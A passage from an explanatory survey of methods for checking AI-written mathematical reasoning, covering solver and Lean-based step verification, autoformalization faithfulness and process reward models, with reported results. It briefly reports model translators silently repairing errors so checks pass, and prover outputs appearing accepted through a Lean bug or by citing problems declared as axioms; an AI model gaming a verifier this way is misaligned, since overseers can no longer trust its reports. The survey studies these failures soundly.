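The two-out-of-three rule certifies slightly more answers than the 105 certified by Theoria or either judge, with slightly higher precision. Requiring Theoria and one judge to agree raises precision to 95% or 96%, but leaves more than half the problems without a certified answer. Saldivar and Slivinski calculate that choosing the best 105 answers from any two methods would give 100% precision, but that choice requires already knowing which answers are right.

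The paper does not report the result of requiring Opus and Codex to agree without Theoria. The other rows imply that both judges accepted about 80 answers, of which about 76 (95%) were right. Pairing either judge with Theoria gives a similar result, so these data give little reason to think that Theoria is a better partner for a whole-proof judge than a second whole-proof judge.

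## Checking steps by computation and formal proof

All of Theoria's judges are language models, including the one that redoes the calculations. A program does that job more reliably. If a solution says that 25 + 144 = 159, a calculator will expose the error every time, using very little computation.

A computer algebra system, such as the free Python library SymPy, can also check algebra. It tests whether two expressions are always equal by subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. For step 2 of the limit solution, it can differentiate x² sin(1/x), subtract the claimed derivative and get 0, which confirms the claim.

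Substituting numbers is cruder but can find a bad step quickly. In the old "proof" that 1 = 2, setting a = b = 1 turns the line (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) into 0 = 0, which is true, and the next line, a + b = b, into 2 = 1, which is false. The step between them, division by a − b, must therefore be wrong. Algebra software might miss this error because it usually cancels a common factor without recording that the factor must be nonzero. But a successful substitution proves very little. For example, √(x²) = x holds at x = 3 but fails at x = −3.

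A checker can use a solver such as Microsoft Research's Z3 to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Z3 looks for values that make every statement in a list true. The checker gives it the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The conclusion follows if no such values exist, and any values that do exist are a counterexample. For "a > b and b > c, so a > c", Z3 would look for numbers with a > b, b > c and a ≤ c, and find none. For "c² = 169, so c = 13", it would find c = −13. Adding the premise c > 0 rules out that value, so the step passes.

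### Letting a model operate the tools

Before a solver can check a written step, somebody has to turn it into formulas, and in practice a language model does this. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, describe a system called MATH-VF that works in two stages:

1. A formalizer rewrites the problem and solution in a simple logical notation. It labels each statement as a fact, assumption, definition, theorem or conclusion, and records which earlier statements each conclusion uses.
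2. A critic judges each conclusion from its premises. It can pass algebra to SymPy and logic to Z3, through further model calls, before it gives its own verdict.

Both are DeepSeek-V3. Almost every conclusion had at most four premises, so the critic's input is far shorter than it would be with all the earlier statements included.

Zhou and Zhang had four models solve MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For each checker, they measured the percentage of solutions it correctly classified as containing an error or being error-free.

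| Model that wrote the solutions | Its own accuracy | Critic without tools | MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.6 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.3 | 89.3 | 94.3 |

A checker that accepted every solution would score roughly the solver's own accuracy. On DeepSeek-V3's solutions, the critic without tools did no better than that. MATH-VF did better in every row, but it also changes the notation and the amount of text the critic reads, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

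MATH-VF averaged 74.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter process reward model. MATH-VF scored 10 points lower than that model on grade-school problems and 2 points higher on one of the two olympiad-level sets.

In the paper's worked example, the critic accepts a false conclusion even though the solver makes no error. The critic has to check that f(x) < 0 implies x² < y, where f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1. The example factorises f(x) as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), but the second factor should be x² − y − 1. Z3 correctly confirms that x² − y + 1 < 0 implies x² < y, so the critic accepts the conclusion. The conclusion fails at x = y = 0, where f(x) = −2 but x² = y. SymPy would not make this factorisation mistake, so perhaps a model wrote the line that looks like SymPy's output, or it is a slip in the paper.

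### VeryTrace

A model that translates a solution may also adjust the problem to fit it. If the solution ignores a condition, for example, the translation might leave the condition out too. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, try to prevent this by splitting the translation in two:

1. **Context.** A model reads only the problem. It lists the starting facts, the background assumptions, the goal and the constraints. Some constraints must hold throughout, others only at the end.
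2. **Translation.** A second call reads the problem, this context and the solution, and rewrites the solution as typed steps.
3. **Checking.** A program checks that each step has the required parts and cites only earlier claims. It also evaluates every constraint and calculation that the translator wrote as executable code. A model audits the rest.
4. **Repair.** If anything fails, the solver receives a report that identifies the step and the problem, and tries again, up to five times.

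A COMPUTE step contains a formula and its claimed value. An ASSUME step takes a premise from the context. A DEDUCE step names a pattern of inference, such as modus ponens or transitivity, or falls back on "direct deduction" if none fits. A CONCLUDE step gives the answer. The triangle solution might become:

| Step | Type | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The legs are 5 and 12 and meet at a right angle | ASSUME | Model |
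| The square of the hypotenuse is the sum of the squares of the legs | DEDUCE (direct) | Model |
| c2 = 5² + 12², giving 169 | COMPUTE | Program |
| c = sqrt(c2), giving 13 | COMPUTE | Program |
| p = 5 + 12 + c, giving 30 | COMPUTE | Program |
| The perimeter is 30 cm | CONCLUDE | Model |

The program checks only that each formula gives the stated value. If the legs met at 60° and the translator left out the second row, 5² + 12² = 169 would still pass. The rule and its side condition are in the rows that a model audits. The code also leaves the premise c > 0 implicit, because sqrt returns the positive root whether or not that choice has been justified.

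The separation in the first two stages is weaker than it sounds, because the translation prompt tells the model to add to the context any assumption stated only in the solution. A false assumption could enter the context this way, and the later audit of ASSUME steps only checks whether they are consistent with the context.

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on the 30 problems from the AIME 2025 competition. They compared it with Natural Program, in which each step cites its premises, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer. The table gives the number of problems solved.

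| Solver | Alone | Natural Program | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 16 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 25 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

The Thinking model did all of VeryTrace's translation and auditing, so the weaker solvers got feedback from a stronger model. The last row is the only exception, and the gain there is two problems.

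With the Thinking model as solver, VeryTrace solved 26 problems when one call handled both the context and the translation. It solved 25, no better than the solver alone, when a model instead of a program did the calculation and constraint checks. These differences are too small to mean much. On 300 robot-navigation tasks, replacing the program with a model lowered the number solved from 271 to 260. This is better evidence that the program helps, though it comes from outside mathematics.

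Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker by itself on ProcessBench's grade-school solutions. It accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. A program rarely gets grade-school arithmetic wrong, so most of these mistakes probably came from the translation or the audits.

Solver checks also work outside mathematics. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of an argument into logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a model proposes a missing premise, and Z3 tests the step again. The user gets a list of the argument's assumptions. Only 15% of arguments about tax law and 25% of those about biomedical questions passed. Of the arguments that passed, 87% in tax law and 84% in biomedicine reached the right answer, compared with 80% and 81% of all arguments in those fields.

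### Side conditions in a formal theorem

Confirming the derivatives in step 2 of the limit solution does not establish whether step 3 may use L'Hôpital's rule. Software that computes limits could show that the limit is 0, so step 5 must be false, but it would not identify step 3 as the source of the mistake.

In a proof assistant, a rule's conditions are part of the theorem. Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics formalized in Lean, contains several versions of L'Hôpital's rule. One covers the case where x approaches a point from the right and both functions tend to 0. Its hypotheses match the rule's usual side conditions, including that f′/g′ tends to some l, and its conclusion is that f/g tends to the same l. Here l can be more general than a number, but to use the theorem to prove that f/g has an ordinary limit, one must show that f′/g′ has that limit.

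When a user applies a theorem in Lean, every condition that is still unproved becomes a goal. Lean therefore produces the list of conditions that other checkers have to compile from a textbook. For step 3 of the limit solution, one of these goals would be impossible to prove, because the quotient of derivatives has no limit. The formal proof would then fail at the step where the written solution misapplies the rule, provided that both use the rule in the same way.

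### One Lean theorem per step

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check a solution by turning each step into a small Lean theorem, with earlier facts as hypotheses and the new claim as the conclusion. The step from c² = 169 to c = 13 might look like this:

`theorem step4 (c : ℝ) (h₁ : c ^ 2 = 169) (h₂ : c > 0) : c = 13`

The theorem would be false without h₂. GPT-4o writes these statements, and a separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove each one. Every step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the translation worked but Lean accepted no proof.

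To see how often this works, Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 solve 500 competition problems, which gave 43,652 steps. GPT-4o turned 30,809 of them (71%) into valid Lean statements, which form a dataset called FormalStep. The prover proved 25,017 (81%) of those statements, so Lean confirmed a statement for 57% of all steps.

For the main test, a small neural network scores each whole solution from its sequence of states. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model and uses the result to pick one of five solutions. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems for which the chosen answer was right.

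| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 49.1 | 40.8 | 76.9 |
| Lean states only | 55.1 | 48.2 | 78.9 |
| Best single reward model | 58.1 | 49.7 | 79.8 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 50.1 | 79.8 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 52.4 | 80.4 |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8 | 62.6 | 87.8 |

The network does surprisingly well given that its input is only the states, not the mathematics. But Safe scores 0.4 to 2.3 points higher than a pair of ordinary reward models, which is a small gain for a method that needs several Lean proof attempts per step.

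### When the prover finds no proof

A statement can go unproved because the step is false, the translation is wrong or the proof is too hard for the prover. In FormalStep, 40% of the unproved steps came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 57% of the proved ones. Rejecting a solution whenever Lean fails to prove a step would therefore discard many good solutions, so Safe uses a score instead.

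A checker can learn more by also trying to prove that the statement is false, as *FaithformBench* does. The possible results are:

| Result in Lean | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| A proof of the statement | The step follows from its premises, or the translation is easier than the step, or the hypotheses contradict each other |
| A proof of its negation | The step is wrong, or the translation is |
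| Neither | The proof is too hard, or the library lacks something it needs, or the statement is false and hard to refute |

An error carried over from an earlier step can make the hypotheses contradictory. If they include both c² = 159 and c² = 169, Lean will accept a proof of any statement from them.

Even a successful proof depends on the translation into Lean. In one of Safe's examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after 60% off. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original and concludes that the original was $36. Lean checks the division but not whether "60% off" means paying 40%, which is where a student would be more likely to go wrong. GPT-4o-mini rated 19% of the FormalStep statements as poor matches for the original step.

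### Translations that repair the mistake

The worst mistranslation for checking is one that fixes the error, so that an invalid step has a true formal version. *FaithformBench* calls this a silent correction. For example, a translator could restore the missing condition in step 3 of the limit solution, as could happen in a prose rewrite, and Lean would then accept a proof of the formal version.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often this happens. They changed one number or symbol in a written proof, or deleted the reasoning behind one claim, and had seven models translate the altered proof. A faithful translation would keep the change, even one that made the proof wrong.

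Five of the seven systems (four models trained to find Lean proofs and the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro) kept a changed number or symbol only 6% of the time on average, among outputs where a judge could tell whether the change was kept. The two systems built for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept 42% and 26% of these changes but still undid most of them. For example, when an altered proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². When a justification was deleted, the models usually supplied a new one.

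These figures probably overstate the problem for a system designed for checking. Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages models to repair errors, and they acknowledge that a prompt that rewards keeping errors might help. The models also had the whole proof, so they could often infer the original value from the surrounding lines.

Requiring a translation to compile can itself cause the system to repair an error in the original step. *LeanSide* helps students write proofs and translates each of their steps into Lean. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices could not be multiplied. Lean rejected the statement because the dimensions didn't match, and the system revised it until it compiled, which removed the student's error. Experts judged that the system had handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully,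 compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

A proof's wording also affects how accurately it is translated. When Gui and colleagues paraphrased correct proofs without changing the mathematics, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's rate of fully correct translations on one set rose from 1.2% to 12.7%, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to 17.6%. A checker built on such a translator might accept one wording of a proof and reject another.

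### Wrong statements in formal benchmarks

Mistranslations also survive in published datasets used to test provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 entries from five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could certify the fault. Half of those 398 cases were in a single collection that declared problems as axioms, which lets a prover "solve" a problem by citing it. Another 79 statements had explicit counterexamples.

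Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions. Every operation in Lean must return a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. The claim that x = 0 solves 1/x = 0 is wrong in ordinary mathematics, but Lean would accept a literal translation of it. The cancellation in the "proof" that 1 = 2 would still fail, because Lean's cancellation theorems require a nonzero divisor.

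A formal statement can also omit part of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case in which the AI system Aristotle solved a Lean version of number 124 in a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial.

Deciding whether an omission matters can be hard even for careful people. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library assumes, so the formal statement is true and merely more general than the exercise.

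Language models are not yet good at finding such faults. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of them, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. It did especially badly on faults in how the formal goal or hypotheses expressed the original.

Lean itself can also have bugs. Before version 4.20.0, one command could make a proof appear accepted when Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, had not verified it. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared accepted because of this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

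### How far formal proof now reaches

In 2025, Zhou and Zhang also asked models to translate correct competition solutions into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and fewer than 10% of the translations passed. Systems that can read Lean's error messages and keep trying now handle much harder mathematics. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took eleven days and six billion tokens of output, and that mathematicians supplied the formal statements to prove and stayed involved. An expert review found Claude good at repairing proofs locally but poor at designing definitions.

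Jana and colleagues built AIProver and tested it on 771 theorems and proofs with no public Lean version. Most came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and the rest from a logic textbook. A system succeeded if any of its four attempts produced a complete Lean proof of the right theorem. Claude Code here is Anthropic's coding agent running Claude Opus 5.

| System | Compiles (%) | Complete proof of the right theorem (%) |
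|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 94.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Code | 92.2 | 41.9 |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100 | 72.5 |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100 | 79.8 |

The best combination cost about $1.55 per attempt, which is cheap for a formal proof. In the last two rows, every theorem compiled, but a fifth to a quarter of the results did not prove the intended theorem. These percentages are also uncertain, because language models judged whether the meanings matched. The gap between compiling and having the right meaning was wider on *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), which tests whether formal statements express the intended theorem. Jana and colleagues report that the best agent got 61.8% of research-level statements to compile, but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

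A formal statement is much easier to check against the intended theorem when it is short. Anyone who knows some Lean can confirm that the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem matches the original, because it needs only whole numbers and powers. But a lemma from a new paper may depend on pages of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the proof establishes.

### A true theorem and a sound derivation

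If the theorem is translated correctly and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true. The written derivation may still be unsound, because the Lean proof may use a different argument.

A prover could show in Lean that x sin(1/x) / x has no limit as x tends to 0, but a written solution that reached the same conclusion by misusing L'Hôpital's rule would still contain an invalid step.

Checking one step at a time helps, but it can still miss a misapplied rule. If a solution gets from 16/64 to 1/4 by "cancelling the sixes", Lean will confirm the equation by arithmetic. To test the rule, the formal version of the step has to use that rule and nothing more powerful. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) takes this approach to proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. It formalizes each written proof segment by segment, so that a gap in the argument is found where it occurs. An automated search for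 any proof of the theorem could miss the gap by finding a different proof.

This requires judging what counts as the same argument. Lean needs every omitted step filled in, so someone has to decide whether an addition is routine or supplies the missing idea. Jana and colleagues write that no reliable check for this exists yet, and they did not score it. As a rough substitute during training, they deduct up to a tenth of the reward if the Lean proof is much shorter or longer than a reference proof, partly because a very short proof tends to rely on heavy automation.

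A reader who only wants to know whether a result is true can rely on the Lean proof if the formal statement is right, since the proof is better evidence than any reading of the prose. A teacher marking the solution, or a researcher measuring how well a model reasons, still has to check the written argument.

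## Training models to judge steps

A process reward model reads the prose without translating it into Lean and scores each step with its estimated probability that the step is correct. Typically, it predicts "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and the score is the probability it assigns to "correct".

Suppose it scores the three steps of a solution 0.98, 0.30 and 0.60. People use such scores in several ways:

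- To find an error, they pick a threshold, say 0.5, and report the earliest step below it, here step 2.
- To choose among several solutions, they multiply each solution's scores (0.18 here) or take the lowest (0.30), and keep the solution with the highest result. Researchers call this best-of-N selection.
- To train a solver, they use the scores as rewards, so that it gets feedback on every step and not only on its answer.

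Multiplying penalises long solutions. Fifty steps that each score 0.98 give a product of only 0.36, while the lowest score is still 0.98.

A score alone gives no reason for the judgment, and what it measures depends on the labels used in training. A model could learn to predict whether a step is valid, or only whether solutions containing such a step tend to reach the correct answer.

### Labels from people

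OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), contains about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution.

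On recent science and mathematics exams, using the resulting model to choose the best of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right reached 63.8%, and a majority vote reached 61.3%.

A person can reject a misapplied theorem even when the answer is right, so human labels could in principle teach a model to check side conditions. But Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these fooled the current model. Only 14.2% of the solutions they collected ended correctly. Relatively few could therefore contain an invalid step that leads to a right answer, which a model judging validity should reject but a model predicting success should accept.

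### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues replaced them with an automatic estimate in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). To label a step, they cut the solution off after that step and had a model finish it N times. If k of the N continuations reach the known answer, the step's soft label is k/N. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches that answer, and 0 otherwise. They used eight continuations per step and trained on the hard labels.

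Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which is different from validity. Consider the misuse of L'Hôpital's rule in step 3 of the limit solution, and the same misuse on x sin(1/x) / x, which really has no limit. The results might be:

| Problem | True answer | Right answers in 8 continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
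| x² sin(1/x) / sin x | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| x sin(1/x) / x | No limit | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

The counts are invented, but the pattern follows from the method. On the first problem, most continuations conclude that there is no limit, and a couple identify the error and switch to a bound. On the second, the invalid inference leads directly to the correct answer. The step breaks the same side condition in both problems, but its soft label is low on the first and 1 on the second, while its hard label is 1 on both.

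Hard labels are especially likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If continuations recover from a certain mistake 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight recovers and the step gets a 1 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A sound step can also get a 0 if the model continuing the solution is too weak to finish the problem.

Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy but found them useful. Reinforcement learning with their reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model of the time, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The labels were less effective for finding errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench. Human labels gave the best results despite having the smallest dataset, followed by labels from a language model, then labels from sampled continuations, which had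 the largest dataset.

Xiong and colleagues tried labels that depend on how a step changes the chance of success. In one version, a step is labelled good only if the success rate after it divided by the rate before it exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 60% to 25% would be labelled bad, although its hard label would be 1. This method would probably catch the misuse in the first row of the table, but it would still label the one in the second row good. The method also takes a lot of compute. With 16 continuations per step, labelling solutions to 40,000 problems took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

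### Labels from formal tools

A formal tool can label a step by testing whether it follows, without using the final answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, call their version of this FoVer. They give a simple logic problem with three facts: A, "if A then B", and "if B then C". A model has to decide whether C follows, and might write:

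1. A, and if A then B. So B.
2. B, and if A then B. So C.

C follows from the facts, but step 2 cites the wrong one. The solver Z3 finds a counterexample in which A and B are true and C is false, so the step is labeled "incorrect". Labeling based on sampled continuations would probably mark this step as correct, because the final answer is right.

For mathematics, Kamoi and colleagues used grade-school word problems and the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle normally stops at the first error. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*, they therefore wrote code that tests each step on the assumption that all the others are correct. A language model had translated the solutions into Isabelle, but mistranslations could not make the labels wrong, because the training data contains the formal version, not the original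 prose.

The final dataset has 40,000 formal steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues tested whether training on it helps models judge steps written in ordinary prose. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. On ProcessBench, training raised this probability from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains were much smaller when the models were used to choose the best of seven solutions, averaging under two points for mathematics.

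Learning to judge formal inferences helps a model judge steps written in prose to some extent, but it can also make the model too strict. In one solution, the trained Llama model lowered a step's score from 1.00 to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, even though the rounding was harmless in that solution.

However, this training probably teaches little about the conditions of theorems, because grade-school problems rarely need a theorem whose conditions could fail. In the earlier version, Isabelle's proof search also found the supporting lemmas, so the translation didn't have to name them. A step could therefore pass because a valid rule gave its conclusion, even if the writer had used an invalid one.

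Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, come closer to training models on the use of rules. They start from a correct chain of logical steps, each stored with its supporting facts, rule and conclusion. Then they corrupt one step, for example by using a rule backwards, and recompute everything after it as if the corrupted step were true. For most errors, a prover confirms that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. That test can fail for a reversed rule, because the conclusion may happen to be true, so in those cases a program checks the rule's direction. Finally, they translate the steps into prose to produce the training text.

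After training on 20,000 such examples, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. The relative gain is large, but the model is still a very poor checker, and the main results don't separate reversed rules from other errors. The rules are also logical templates, whereas recognising a side condition in analysis or algebra usually takes mathematical knowledge.

### Labels from paired Lean proofs

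Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, use Lean to label proofs written in ordinary prose:

1. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 for some theorems, receives a theorem and writes a proof in one attempt. It pairs each sentence of prose with a line of Lean. It never sees Lean's response, so it has no chance to correct its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the formal proof. If a line fails, the error points to one sentence.
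3. Another model call reads Lean's output. If only the syntax is wrong, it may patch the line once. If the mathematics is wrong, it names the first bad step and the type of error. It discards the proof if the prose and the Lean code disagree.
4. Every step before the failure gets the label "correct". The failing step and everything after it get "incorrect".

The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs contain an error. The model trained on it reads only the prose, so nobody has to formalize a proof to check it.

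Some labels are wrong even though Lean helps produce them. In one proof, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the matching Lean line names the lemma in a form that Lean's library doesn't accept. The model call classified this as "theorem misapplication". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps of that class without seeing the labels, and it judged 26 sound. They therefore removed every proof whose first error was in this class or in three others with the same problem.

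This removed many false labels, but presumably also some real misapplied theorems. The paper defines "theorem misapplication" as using a lemma where its hypotheses do not hold, as happens in step 3 of the limit solution. A separate class for missing cases and side conditions stayed in the dataset. It made up at most 11.3% of the incorrect proofs before filtering, since the paper lists two larger classes and the smaller of those made up 11.3%.

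Many of the remaining error labels may be wrong too. In each of those two larger classes, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Labels on correct proofs look much better; Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52.

The trained verifier writes out its reasoning, then labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

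For a flawed proof, R is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels as correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels as incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6, R is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it labels all six steps as correct, R is 0. For a proof without errors, R is 1 if the verifier labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

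Each trained version in the main comparison starts from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and receives 500 updates. The last row shows a much stronger general model that received only a prompt.

| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 48.2 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
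| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The columns use different measures. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held out from the same dataset, and a checker gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. ProcessBench uses the harmonic mean described earlier, and PRMBench measures how often a checker finds the first error. IMO-GradingBench contains olympiad proofs graded by humans. Its figure is the average of two accuracies, one on fully correct proofs and one on all others, so random guessing would score 50.

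A verifier trained on LeanPRM also did better on Hard2Verify than one trained on PRM800K. Training on LeanPRM helped less when the verifier had to choose one of 16 olympiad proofs. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% of all the proofs were correct, so it seems to have learned little from short solutions that applies to proofs.

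The solver in the second row improved from 30.0% to 47.5% on its own validation problems, but it was no better than the original model at checking. Increasing the verifier's size from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters barely changed its score on LeanPRM-Bench, which was 75.0 for the larger model. A 0.6-billion-parameter verifier rose from 22.7 to 54.0.

The LeanPRM-Bench column probably overstates the improvement. Its proofs come from the same process as the training data, so a verifier can score higher by learning patterns specific to that process. For example, a proof that stops before its conclusion counts as wrong at its last step, even if that step is true. Four commercial models, including Fable 5.1, all disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 proofs, and given the audit, some of those labels may be wrong. The results on human-graded olympiad proofs are better evidence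 of improvement.

Training on LeanPRM barely improved results on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this is because any unjustified step is labeled an error in their data, but in ProcessBench only if the gap affects the solution's validity. They haven't tested this directly.

### Judges that explain before they decide

Most older process reward models give a score without any analysis. Xiong and colleagues trained a judge, STEPWISER, that first writes an analysis of the new step and then calls it positive or negative. It earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label from sampled continuations and 0 otherwise. They compared it with simpler versions based on the same Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

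| Training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, verdict only | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, analysis then verdict | 60.5 |
| As above, without balancing the labels | 47.9 |

Writing an analysis added about 13 points here, but only 2 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a judge apparently must be fairly capable to benefit from the extra text. Balancing means discarding examples until half the labels are positive. Without it, 56.5% of labels were positive, and the judge accepted steps too readily.

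The judge also helps while the solver is writing a solution. If the judge rejects a step, the solver deletes it and tries again, up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.9% when it used the best judge without an analysis. These models are from 2025, and the untrained Qwen3-4B in the LeanPRM tests scores higher on ProcessBench, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

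The judge's instructions are to decide whether a step contains an explicit error, but its reward depends on whether continuations succeed. If the judge correctly flagged the use of L'Hôpital's rule in the x sin(1/x) / x example, it would get no reward, because all the continuations reach the right answer. The improvement on ProcessBench, where people labelled the errors, suggests that such conflicts are not common enough to ruin the training, though they may still be common among steps that misapply a theorem.

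### Step labels and answer labels in one model

These systems are hard to compare because they differ in base model, data and training method. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same model to compare human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only by whether the answer is right.

Their model treats the derivation as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For each step t, it estimates a probability αₜ that the step breaks a valid derivation and a probability βₜ that it repairs a broken one. If pₜ is the probability that the derivation is valid after step t, then

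pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ, with p₀ = 1.

One solution computes 25 + 144 = 159, uses that sum to get c ≈ 12.6, and then corrects the sum to 169. If α is 0.9 for the first step, p falls to 0.10. If the second step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, p stays low, at about 0.11. If the correction has α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, p rises to about 0.91. The final score depends on every step, so a label on the answer alone can still train the estimates for earlier steps.

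| Labels used | Best-of-N selection | Search for a solution | ProcessBench | Training a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

All columns except ProcessBench give the percentage of problems solved. When trained on answer labels alone, the model chose solutions almost as well as when trained on both kinds of labels, but it scored 9.6 points lower at finding errors. A reward model can therefore be good at picking right answers without being as good at finding the wrong step, so best-of-N results are weak evidence of how well a model checks steps.

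Gan and colleagues conclude that step labels remain important for evaluating steps in detail. But step labels alone beat answer labels alone by only 2.1 points on ProcessBench, so the benefit comes from combining the two. The answer labels were also cleaner than usual, because a language model had filtered out solutions where the correctness of the answer didn't match the validity of the reasoning. Unfiltered answer labels might do worse.

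### Do trained judges learn to check side conditions?

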